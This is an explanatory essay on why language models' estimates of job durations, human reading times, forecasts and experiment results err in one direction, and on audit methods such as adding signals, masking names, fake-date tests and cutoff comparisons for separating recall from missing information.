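The forum post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports how well two coding agents predicted the length of their own runs. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of predicted on actual time was 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Even an ideal estimator would have a slope of 0.24 if its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with actual times, although the post treats a slope of 1 as the mark of perfect predictions. The averages are clearer evidence of a fault in GPT-5.5's predictions, which averaged 72 minutes for runs that averaged 17.5. Claude's predictions averaged 99 minutes for runs that averaged 85.

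*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) groups duration predictions by task difficulty. OLMo3-7B, a small open model, predicted 1.79 times the actual duration for easy tasks and 0.39 times for very hard ones. This pattern probably reflects a failure to use the available evidence, although it resembles the compression toward the middle that an ideal estimator would show. A task's description at least partly reveals its difficulty, and an ideal estimator would take that into account.

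The same model can compress its estimates toward the middle on one test and overestimate throughout another. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long human experts would need for various tasks. On a set of software problems, the estimates were too close together to separate the longer tasks properly. On cybersecurity puzzles, both models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. The reference times for the puzzles came from the first people to solve them in a competition. A typical expert would presumably take longer, so some of the overestimation may come from the choice of reference times.

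METR's transcript study gave the model more evidence. GPT-5 read condensed records of coding sessions, including the code changes, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with 34 human estimates on a logarithmic scale. METR compares this with Claude's 0.46 on the tickets, but Anthropic checked Claude against recorded times, while METR checked GPT-5 against other estimates. A person and a model can agree because they overlook the same difficulty.

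GPT-5's estimates were higher than the human ones in most of the 34 cases, and some of METR's explanations involve missing information that would have lowered them. GPT-5 read each session separately, so its estimates could not account for later sessions that undid the work. It also tended to count a task as finished when the user left without complaining.

More context does not necessarily change an estimate. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked three leading models how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce code changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models agreed closely on which changes would take longer, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But for the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so at least one model had the wrong scale.

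For 20 of these changes, Epoch then gave the models all of the altered code instead of a sample, along with tools for reading files. The median shift in the estimates was zero. This suggests the sample already contained most of what the models could use from the code. The models may still have lacked relevant information, because the finished code may contain no trace of the approaches an engineer would have tried and abandoned.

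## When is a one-sided error itself a sign of memorisation?

Researchers who study reading sometimes treat an underestimate as evidence that a model has memorised too much. They use language models to predict how long people spend on each word of a text. Larger models tend to underestimate the time spent on names and rare words, apparently because they have stored far more text than any reader has.

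This is consistent with the finding that recalling an answer shrinks the error. The answers here are reading times, which nobody suspects the models of having memorised. The models may instead have memorised the kind of text that people were reading, and researchers use that text to predict the times.

### From a probability to a reading time

The method starts from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

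surprisal = −log₂(probability)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits, and a word that the model predicts with certainty has a surprisal of 0. According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal.

Researchers measure reading times by tracking people's eyes, or by showing them a text one word at a time and recording how long they take to press a key for the next word. They then fit a regression that predicts each word's reading time from its surprisal and simpler properties such as its length. The regression estimates how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an estimate of about 2 milliseconds per bit for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. At that rate, a word with 6 bits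 of surprisal should take about 12 milliseconds longer to read than an equally long word that the model predicted with certainty.

Because the regression is fitted to actual reading times, its errors average about zero over the words used to fit it. It can still underestimate reading times for one kind of word, but only if it overestimates them for others.

### Larger models and names

Studies up to about 2020 mostly found that models that predicted the next word better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for larger models. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories word by word, and from eye-tracking of ten people who read 67 newspaper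 editorials. Within every family, each increase in size made surprisal a worse predictor of reading times.

Oh and Schuler then looked for the kinds of word responsible, and names ranked first for every model family in both datasets. The predicted times for names were too short, increasingly so as models got larger. Other nouns and adjectives showed a similar pattern. For the words most affected, average surprisal typically differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models.

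For example, a model that has stored the name "Elvis Presley" gives "Presley" a probability close to one after "Elvis", so the word's surprisal is close to zero and the regression predicts that people will read it quickly. But people read names more slowly than common nouns such as "singer", because names call up associations.

Most readers could also guess "Presley", so this example does not depend on the model knowing more than they do. The time readers spend on associations is an omitted signal that would make the estimates for names too low with any model. But it does not explain why the underestimates grow as the model gets larger, since the readers were the same people throughout.

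For modal verbs such as "could", the errors grew in the other direction: larger GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models predicted reading times that were too long, even though surprisal for these words differed by less than 1 bit between the smallest and largest models. Oh and Schuler attribute this to the regression. An invented text with equal numbers of three kinds of word shows how this can happen. Its readers take exactly 300 milliseconds per word, plus 2 for each bit of the small model's surprisal. The large model differs only in having memorised the names.

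| Kind of word | Actual time (ms) | Surprisal, small model | Surprisal, large model | Time predicted from large model (ms) | Error (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very predictable, such as "of" | 302 | 1 | 1 | 302 | 0 |
| Modal verbs | 308 | 4 | 4 | 314 | +6 |
| Names | 320 | 10 | 4 | 314 | −6 |

The best straight line for the large model is 298 milliseconds plus 4 milliseconds per bit of surprisal. The rate doubles because the surprisals now cover a narrower range, while the reading times vary as much as before. Names and modal verbs have the same surprisal, so they get the same predicted reading time, which is too short for names and too long for modal verbs. Memorising the names has therefore caused an overestimate for words the model did not memorise.

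### What have the larger models memorised?

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, found that the pattern extends beyond names to rare words in general. They added a fourth model family, Pythia, and two more sets of reading times. They then divided the words into fifths by frequency and, within each fifth, summed the squared errors separately for underestimates and overestimates. The disadvantage of larger models was greatest for the rarest fifth, where it came mostly from underestimates.

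Copies of the Pythia models saved at various stages of training show when the problem starts. For roughly the first two billion tokens, models of different sizes assigned similar surprisals to words. After that, the larger models became better at predicting rare words, and their errors in predicting reading times for those words rose more steeply.

One possible reason is that the test passages were in the models' training data. Many are available online, and one dataset uses an Agatha Christie novel. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two large collections of training text for the passages from five reading datasets and found few long matches. They then trained models of three sizes on text that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage, and the larger models still predicted reading times worse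 in all five datasets.

The researchers also trained the same models further on the test passages. This made the predictions of reading times worse, especially for the larger models. Memorising the passages can therefore produce the pattern, but the pattern also appears without it. Oh and colleagues conclude that larger models predict rare words well because they have learned complex associations between words, rather than memorised exact sequences. However, a limit of 11 tokens still allows "Elvis Presley" to appear in the training text any number of times. The experiment makes memorised passages an unlikely explanation, but it does not show how much the models rely on memorised names and stock phrases.

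Memorised facts could also explain a one-sided error. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. A model that has stored this fact will give "Tupelo" a high probability, while many readers will not expect it. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 models trained on as many as 15 trillion. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation observational and preliminary. They propose measuring how long people take to read such sentences and asking them whether they already knew the fact.

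### Text the model has just read

A model can also remember its own prompt too well. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) asked 100 people to guess upcoming words in passages that repeated up to three times, and compared their guesses with GPT-2's. For one passage, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved gradually, while the model was almost perfect after a single presentation.

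Reading times show the same mismatch. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking data from 360 people who read newspaper articles and reread some of them in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*. To imitate rereading, the researchers put the paragraph in the model's prompt twice and calculated surprisal for the second copy. Surprisal fell to nearly zero and no longer helped predict reading times. When the prompt contained the paragraph only once, surprisal still predicted how long people spent on each word when rereading.

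With surprisal near zero for every word, the usual 2 milliseconds per bit would add almost nothing to the predicted reading times, so the predictions for difficult words would be too short. Refitting the regression to the second reading, as Gruteke Klein and colleagues did, corrects the average but cannot recover which words people found difficult. The model's memory of the text comes entirely from the prompt, so choosing a text from after the training cutoff would not prevent the problem.

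### A poor fit without the underestimates

If memorisation makes the predicted reading times for rare words too short, the direction of the errors can also be evidence against memorisation. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) used it this way in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*. They trained small transformers (13.69 million parameters), the type of neural network behind most language models. A standard transformer has equally good access to every earlier word in its context. In the modified version, the ten most recent tokens stayed fully available and the influence of earlier ones faded with distance, roughly as in human memory.

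Thamma and Heilbron trained ten pairs of models on 10 million words of text and another ten pairs on 100 million, amounts that a child might encounter. The models in each pair started with the same weights and were trained on the text in the same order. The models with fading memory were slightly better at predicting the next word, and they scored higher on a grammar test, by 1.0 percentage points with the smaller training set and 2.3 with the larger one. But their surprisals predicted reading times less well, both for the ten stories and for the newspaper editorials.

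This looked like the problem with larger models, so Thamma and Heilbron checked for two signs of memorisation. They divided the words into fifths by frequency and compared the squared errors of the two versions. They found the first sign, as the models with fading memory did especially badly on rare words. They then separated the underestimates from the overestimates, as in the 2024 study. If memorisation were responsible, the extra error on rare words should have come mainly from underestimates, but they found no evidence that it did.

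They conclude that a different mechanism was at work but do not identify it. Memorisation was already an unlikely explanation, because both versions had trained on the same text and the one with the poorer memory did worse. The direction of the errors is also evidence against memorisation, whereas their concentration on rare words would have been misleading on its own.

The larger models' results also have a rival explanation. Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often a word follows the one or two words before it. Readers usually move on from a word within a quarter of a second, which may be too soon for them to use everything they have read so far. Models come closest to these simple statistics early in training, and Michaelov and Levy found that the models'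 surprisals generally matched reading times best at about the same point. A larger model could therefore predict reading times less well because it makes better use of the whole context, whether or not it has memorised anything.

Larger models also don't always do worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained Chinese models of five sizes on the same text. The largest model best predicted how long people spent on the words of a detective novel, but smaller models did better for news reports and encyclopedia-style passages.

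### Underestimates without memorised text

Predicted reading times can also be far too short when memorisation is unlikely to be the cause. Timkey and colleagues studied sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm despite having asked for beef." Most readers first assume the girl is feeding the lamb. At "remained", they have to work out that someone fed the lamb to her.

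In an experiment with 2,000 people, readers spent over 300 milliseconds longer on "remained" and the next two words when the sentence began "The girl fed the lamb" than when it began "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal for those words was only about 4 bits higher. At 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too short.

Oh and Linzen suggested that such sentences are easy for models because models can track several interpretations at once. Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that explicitly represent a sentence's grammatical structure. They limited the number of structures a model could track at a time, from 1,000 down to 1. Tighter limits generally increased the predicted delay, but it remained far too short, even when the researchers removed every structure that matched the correct interpretation. They suggest that readers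 go back and reanalyse the sentence, which takes time that surprisal does not capture.

### Memorising the evidence or the target

If reanalysis explains the delay, the predictions are too low because surprisal leaves out the time reanalysis takes. For "Tupelo", the prediction is too low because the model has more information than the readers did. The sign of the error is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs to consider what the model could have memorised and how that would affect the estimate.

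If the model had memorised the reading times themselves and reported them, its errors would shrink. Memorising the text people read makes the predicted times too short, because the method uses how easily the model predicts each word to estimate how easily people read it. In the baseball study, GPT-4.1 estimated each fan's rating directly, so having seen a comment in training would not lower the estimate merely by making the comment's words more predictable.

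Estimates of job length are a less clear case. A model that had memorised how long a job took should give a better estimate. But if it had memorised only the finished code, it might underestimate the time, because it would already have the solution that the developer had to work out. This is speculation, but such an error would look the same as one caused by a problem that the ticket did not mention.

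## How can an evaluator tell missing information from recall?

A model that overlooks a signal and a model that half remembers the answer can give the same estimates, so an evaluator cannot always tell them apart by their errors. She can learn more by changing the test and seeing how the estimates change. Adding evidence should improve the estimates if the model lacked it, and removing names and dates should make them worse if the model relied on memory. New items show how a model performs when it cannot recall the answer. She can also compare the model with a second one.

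### Adding the suspected signal

If estimates of job length are too low because tickets never mention testing, telling the model how long the testing took should raise them. A model that simply reports a stored answer has no reason to change it. When a model blends the two, its response depends on w, the weight that the recalled answer gets in Zhang and Stadie's equation. If the new information would raise the honest estimate by d, then

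change in estimate = (1 − w) × d

Suppose the testing took 12 hours. The estimate should rise by 12 hours if the model recalls nothing, by 6 if it gives the recalled answer half the weight, and not at all if it recites the recorded time.

A small response to the new information does not prove recall. The model may already have allowed for a typical amount of testing, or it may give the information too little weight.

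A smaller mean error does not prove that the model needed the particular information it was given. In a survey of fans, half might see their team win and rate the day 8, while the other half see their team lose and rate it 6. Given only the fans' comments, a model guesses 6 for everyone. When told that the team won, it adds 2 points.

| Information given to the model | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
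|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 |
| The result of the fan's own game | 0 | 0 |
| The result of a randomly chosen game | 0 | 1 |

Random results remove the mean error as well as correct ones do, because they raise half of the estimates by 2 points. Only correct results make individual estimates more accurate. An evaluator who adds a signal should therefore also try a shuffled version of it.

The closest evidence comes from studies that added information to the prompt for other reasons. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had run with people. In one, participants judged a proposal after learning which country it came from. The country had no detectable effect on people who answered alone. It affected GPT-4o's answers when the model received only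 the task, but not when the prompt also described a participant's background, attitudes and personality. In the other two experiments, GPT-4o matched the human result with or without these profiles.

The human results appeared in 2022, before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so they could have been in its training data. But a model repeating the published result would not have needed the profiles, which suggests that GPT-4o's answers depended at least partly on the prompt. Shuffling the profiles would show whether their content mattered.

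In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to forecast the results of experiments from plans economists had registered in advance. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer, although the relationship varied between models. The extra information may have helped, but researchers may also write longer plans for studies that are easier to predict. Giving a model long and short versions of the same plan would better test whether the extra information helps.

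### Hiding names and dates

Recall usually needs a cue, such as a company's name or a date. Researchers in finance have therefore tried removing these details from news stories before asking a model for a forecast. This should have little effect on forecasts based on the story's content, but should worsen those based on recall of what happened next.

Even when a company's name is masked, the rest of the text may identify the event. Gao and colleagues used the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". Replacing "Kodak" with "a company" would not disguise the event much. The researchers consider masking useful but incomplete, and cite *The Memorization Problem*, which found that masking did not prevent recall.

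Masking can also worsen forecasts that don't rely on recall. Someone predicting how much a company will invest would reasonably use knowledge of its industry and history. Hiding the company's name removes that knowledge along with any recalled answer, so a fall in accuracy could come from either loss.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by masking clean items too. Suppose masking raises the mean squared error by 0.03 on old items and by 0.01 on clean ones. The model has no answers to recall for the clean items, so the 0.01 reflects lost background knowledge. The other 0.02 on the old items could be due to recall. This assumes that names are equally informative in both sets, but they may be less informative for the newer items if the model knows less about recent developments at each company.

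Masking the names may also change the mean signed error. If the average underestimate grows from 5 hours to 10 hours, the model had probably been using the names to recall answers or background that hid part of its bias.

### Asking for the answer without the evidence

Gao and colleagues did the opposite of masking when they asked Llama-3.3-70B about share prices. They kept the company's name and the date and removed everything else. The recall likelihood, which they call lookahead propensity, is the total probability that the model gives to "up" and "down" rather than "unknown". It is near 1 when the model is very likely to give a direction and near 0 when it is very likely to answer "unknown".

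A model might have stored an answer without using it in a forecast. To test for that, Gao and colleagues fitted this regression:

outcome = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × recall likelihood + b₃ × (forecast × recall likelihood) + remainder

The third coefficient, b₃, shows whether the forecast predicts the outcome more strongly when the model is more likely to recall it. If recalled answers do not influence the forecasts, b₃ should be zero. A positive value suggests that they do, but its size does not measure how much.

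In the first test, the model read 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 and rated each as good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. A rating one step higher was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When the recall likelihood was one standard deviation higher, that difference grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third.

The second test used transcripts of calls between companies and investors to forecast capital spending two quarters later. The same increase in recall likelihood strengthened the forecast's effect by about 12 per cent, but this was only just statistically significant. The result also depended on few cases, because recall likelihood was above 0.5 for only 2.1 per cent of the 106,994 observations.

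In both tests, b₃ was no longer significant after the model's training cutoff. Recall would explain this, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the recall likelihood was practically zero throughout that period, which left almost no variation for estimating b₃.

A positive b₃ might also arise without leaked answers. The model could give only three ratings, so "good" covered both small and large price rises. If the model is more likely to recall days when prices moved a lot, each step in the rating will correspond to a larger return on those days, even if the ratings come entirely from the headlines. Comparing days with similar share price volatility would help to rule this out.

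An evaluator who has found a one-sided error can calculate the mean error separately for items with high and low recall likelihood. If the model underestimates by 10 hours where it seems to recall nothing and by 2 hours where it seems confident, recall may be hiding the effect of missing information. However, the two groups could differ in other ways, and a model that declines to answer directly may still have memorised something.

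### Changing the date in the prompt

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) changed only the dates in economic forecasting prompts. One prompt was set in May 2005 and gave the US central bank's interest rate (3.0 per cent), economic growth (3.6 per cent) and inflation (3.5 per cent). They asked the model for the interest rate a year later and told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt had the same figures and instruction but was set in February 2030.

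If the model follows the instruction, it has the same information in both cases and should give the same range of forecasts. If it uses what it knows about 2005 and 2006, the forecasts will probably differ, because it has no such knowledge of 2030.

In a second version of the test, both prompts allowed the model to use information up to May 2005. This included training data about the economy at that time, such as recent policy statements. The model would have no equivalent data for a real forecast made long after its training ended. A difference between the dates could therefore come from leaked outcomes or from this extra context, and either would make past forecasts a poor guide to future accuracy.

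Eliseev and Seleznev ran the tests on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 forecasts each of the interest rate, inflation and growth for each real date and its fake counterpart. None of the models passed either test.

An evaluator would have learned much less from a single answer. In reply to the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2 predicted an interest rate of 5.0 per cent, which was exactly right. Its explanation cited only older experience and reached that figure by assuming eight quarter-point rises. That is a reasonable forecast, but the model could also have known the answer and produced an explanation to fit it.

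The tests work only if nothing else makes a model respond to the date. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev allowed knowledge up to August 2025 and moved the forecast date as far as 2035. The forecasts still changed, but mostly much less than they had between the real and fake dates. A model could still fail the tests without using later information, for example by treating the forecast date as the limit on its knowledge. It could also pass if it used later information in the same way for both dates.

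An evaluator could compare both sets of forecasts with the actual outcomes, since a difference between the sets does not show which is more accurate. If using the real dates consistently brings the forecasts closer to what happened, recall becomes a better explanation than an arbitrary sensitivity to dates.

### Testing on results that nobody had published

If a model's errors on clean items are one-sided, recall of those answers cannot be the reason. The training data can still influence the errors in other ways. For example, a model that has read many "no" outcomes can become less likely to answer "yes" to new questions.

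Forecasts of experiments are useful here because researchers often register a study long before they publish it. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 how people would respond under each condition, then calculated the predicted effects by comparing the simulated responses across conditions. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people.

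The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model could predict which effects would be larger without having seen the results. But the predicted effects were systematically too large. The abstract reports this for published and unpublished studies together. The high correlation for unpublished studies doesn't show whether the model exaggerated their effects too, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

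The exaggeration is still some evidence against accurate recall. If GPT-4 had remembered and used most of the published effects, its predictions for those studies should have been about the right size. It may have exaggerated because it learned from a scientific literature that favours striking results, and so came to expect large effects. Or the simulated participants may have responded to every word of a text that real participants skimmed.

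Exaggerating a negative effect produces a negative signed error, so errors can cancel when effects run in both directions. Suppose one treatment raises support for a policy by 10 points and another lowers it by 10, and a model predicts +20 and −20. Its errors are +10 and −10, which average to zero even though both predictions are twice the size of the true effects. Reversing the order of the groups in a comparison also reverses the sign of its error. The slope of truth on estimate avoids this problem. Here it is 0.5, because the true effects are half the size of the predictions.

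Vivalt provides this kind of evidence for newer models. Her main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 economics papers, all first shared in 2026. She tested each of six models only on papers that appeared after its reported cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, that left 862 questions from 21 papers. The model's median absolute error on these questions was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, and its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a forecast equal to the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for a forecast of zero.

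Those measures ignore direction, but Vivalt also fitted lines to the forecasts and results, and the slopes for the three newest models were 0.86 to 0.90. If she fitted the lines to predict the result from the forecast, as in her comparison of grouped forecasts, a forecast effect of 0.20 corresponds to a real effect of about 0.17 or 0.18. The newer models would then exaggerate effects only slightly. Sampling noise in the published results should not distort these slopes much, because the models could not have predicted it.

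A publication date alone can't establish that a paper's results were absent from a model's training data, so she excluded papers if slides, a seminar abstract or media coverage might have revealed any of their results earlier. When prompted for any results they could recall, the models gave none for the papers she kept, but recognised some from papers she had excluded.

The plans themselves could contain hints, since some described pilot study findings. Without those papers, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.023 instead of 0.021. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, and the models still did better than the average of the remaining papers. If a few undetected leaks had produced the good results, removing these papers should have exposed them.

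The group experiments that Zhu and colleagues simulated are not a clean test for GPT-4o, but they show that errors can go in different directions. In five of six comparisons, the treatment moved human and simulated groups the same way. Human groups of equals were more likely to suspect hostile intent when a military incident killed people, but the simulated groups showed no detectable effect. In groups with a leader, the simulated leaders responded to the source of a proposal, but human leaders did not detectably do so. The evidence for this second error is weak, because the difference between the human and simulated effects was not statistically significant.

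### Looking for a jump at the training cutoff

An evaluator who simply compares accuracy before and after the training cutoff can mistake fresher background knowledge for recalled answers. Suppose a model's mean squared error rises steadily by 0.002 a month as its knowledge goes out of date. The average for the year after the cutoff will be 0.024 higher than for the year before, even if no answers leaked.

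Zhang and Stadie think a gradual decline of this kind explains why four models failed the check on questions they could not have seen. When the researchers compared all five models over the same period, the gaps all shrank sharply, which supports the view that leaked answers had not caused them.

Zhang and Stadie therefore look for a sudden change in accuracy at the cutoff. They assume that accuracy without recall changes smoothly over time, and that the model can recall only outcomes from before the cutoff. In the example above, the error is almost the same on questions just before and just after the cutoff, so there is no jump. If leakage had lowered the earlier errors by 0.05, the error would rise by about 0.05 at the cutoff.

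The method measures leakage only close to the cutoff, and it can underestimate leakage there because the web may contain little about the final weeks before the cutoff. Some questions from after the cutoff may also have had nearly certain answers before it, which would make the boundary even less clear.

They tested the method on the two copies of a model that they had trained on invented news reports, with and without the outcomes.

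| | Copy that read the outcomes | Copy that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after difference | +0.053 | +0.001 |
| Jump at the cutoff | +0.052 | +0.012 |

A positive number means the model's squared error, relative to human forecasts, was lower before the cutoff. The jump was significant only for the copy that had read the outcomes, and there was no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier.

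But the estimate was too large. Reading the outcomes had improved scores on the planted questions by only 0.024 on average. Much of the remaining difference came from the copy's tendency to answer "no", which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff. A jump can therefore reflect worse forecasts after the cutoff as well as better ones before it.

### Comparing with a model that has not seen the answers

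A second model can show how much harder the later questions are. It must be free of leaked answers to the questions in the test, which a model with an earlier cutoff may be. Suppose the two models have these mean squared errors:

| | Questions before the first model's cutoff | Questions after it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Control model | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

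The control model's increase of 0.03 cannot be due to leakage. If the other model would have had the same increase without leaked answers, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.02 of its increase. That model's adjusted error on the earlier questions is then 0.17.

The control's accuracy must decline over time in the same way as the tested model's, though the two need not be equally accurate. A weak control may know so little about current events that its forecasts hardly get worse, which makes the better model's normal decline look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They found no significant leakage when the control was GPT-5, chosen because its performance over time was more similar, but the estimate rose to 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

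That null result has limits. Qwen's documentation gives only the year of its cutoff, 2026, so the model could have seen answers from both before and after the dividing date, July 2025. Equal leakage on both sides would cancel out in the comparison. The tests could also reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model.

They also combined the two methods by measuring whether a model's advantage over a control changed abruptly at its cutoff. On programming problems from dated contests, GPT-4o's success rate relative to later models dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff in October 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither had a significant drop at the other dates tested. The method thus detected leakage that earlier work had already documented on these problems.

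The results for forecasting questions were less clear. None of four recent models had a significant jump at its own cutoff when Zhang and Stadie compared it with two other current models. They also compared one of the four, GPT-5.5, with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, while the largest change they found at dates without a cutoff was 0.048. But only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and the comparison with the two current models gave a smaller, non-significant estimate of 0.034.

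The same subtraction works for the mean signed error as well as for accuracy. Suppose a model underestimates ratings by 0.4 points before its cutoff and by 0.9 after it, while the control's underestimate grows from 0.7 to 0.8. Without leakage, the first model's underestimate would presumably also have grown by 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9, so leakage hid half of the underestimate before the cutoff.

### A worked audit

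In this invented example, an evaluator tests four models on five old jobs that took 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 hours. Each job included 10 hours of testing that its ticket does not mention.

- The recalling model remembers four of the recorded times and confuses the third job with the second.
- The omitting model estimates everything correctly except the testing, which it leaves out.
- The compressing model allows for the testing, but then moves every estimate halfway towards 40 hours.
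- The mixed model leaves out the testing and underestimates the other work by 10 hours. It also remembers the recorded time and gives it half the weight.

| True length (hours) | Recalling | Omitting | Compressing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

The evaluator calculates the mean error, the share of exact answers and the slope from regressing the true values on the estimates. She then adds a note about the 10 hours of testing to each ticket and asks the model again.

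| | Recalling | Omitting | Compressing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error (hours) | −4 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Exact answers | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Slope of truth on estimate | 0.93 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average change after adding the note (hours) | 0 | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Mean error with the note (hours) | −4 | 0 | −10 | −5 |

The mean error does not separate the omitting, compressing and mixed models. The slope identifies the compressing model, whose estimates are too close together. The recalling model stands out for its exact answers, although a very capable model with full information could also give them. The note does not distinguish the recalling model from the compressing one, because neither changes its estimates.

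The omitting and mixed models give the same estimate for every job, so no calculation based on those estimates can tell them apart. Only the note reveals a difference, because it raises the omitting model's estimates by 10 hours and the mixed model's by 5.

Even then, the evaluator cannot be sure that the smaller response comes from recall. A model with no memory of the jobs might leave out the testing and then, when told about it, add only half the time needed for it. She can check by repeating the audit on new jobs that none of the models can have seen and that need the same amount of testing.

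| | Mean error, old jobs | Change with the note, old jobs | Mean error, new jobs | Change with the note, new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting model | −10 | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Mixed model | −10 | +5 | −20 | +10 |
| Omitting model that gives the note half weight | −10 | +5 | −10 | +5 |

On new jobs, the mixed model has no recalled times to halve its errors, and it responds fully to the note. The model that gives the note half weight behaves as it did before.

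The new jobs may not be so similar to the old ones. If they included 20 hours of testing, the omitting model's mean error would also grow to −20, and the evaluator might conclude that the model had been recalling the old answers. Telling it about all 20 hours would remove the error. The mixed model's estimates would still be 10 hours too low after it was correctly told about the testing, because it also underestimates the other work.

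## What do one-sided errors do to conclusions, and can they be corrected?

If a model underestimates every job by ten hours, a company that adds up the estimates will badly underestimate the year's work. But if the company only wants to know whether one team's jobs take longer than another's, the ten hours cancel out when it subtracts one team's average from the other's. A model whose errors average zero can still distort this comparison if it overestimates one team's jobs and underestimates the other's.

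*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research that uses language models in place of human participants. Suppose a model predicts how much two equal-sized groups, each supporting a different political party, would donate. Its predictions are half a unit too high for one group and half a unit too low for the other.

| | True average | Model's average | Mean error |
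|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Party B | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The mean error over all the supporters is zero, but the estimated difference is one unit too large. If the model had instead scored Party A's supporters too low and Party B's too high, both averages would have been 4.5 and the difference would have disappeared.

With Party A coded as 1 and Party B as 0, the general formula is

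estimated difference = true difference + covariance(group, error) / variance(group)

For two groups of equal size, the variance of the code is 0.25. The covariance is the average product of code and error, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, minus the product of their averages, which is zero. The formula therefore adds 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. A constant error has zero covariance with any variable, so it drops out. The same formula gives the error in a fitted slope when a researcher relates the estimates to a number such as income.

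In the baseball surveys, the errors are one-sided on average but also vary between groups. GPT-4.1 underestimated the ratings of fans who gave a 6 by about 1.5 points more than those of fans who gave a 10, so its estimates would show a gap of about 5.5 points between the two groups instead of the actual 4.

Highly accurate labels can still bias conclusions. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were right 90 per cent of the time produced a bias of roughly 30 per cent in a later regression. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

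### Adding a constant or fitting a line

Suppose a model estimated the lengths of a company's four finished jobs from tickets that left out some of the work. The company can add the average shortfall of 10 hours to every estimate, or it can fit a straight line that predicts the true length from the estimate. For these jobs, the line is 1.5 × estimate − 5.

| Job | Team | True hours | Estimate | Estimate plus 10 | Estimate from the line |
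|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | B | 30 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | A | 45 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| 4 | B | 65 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
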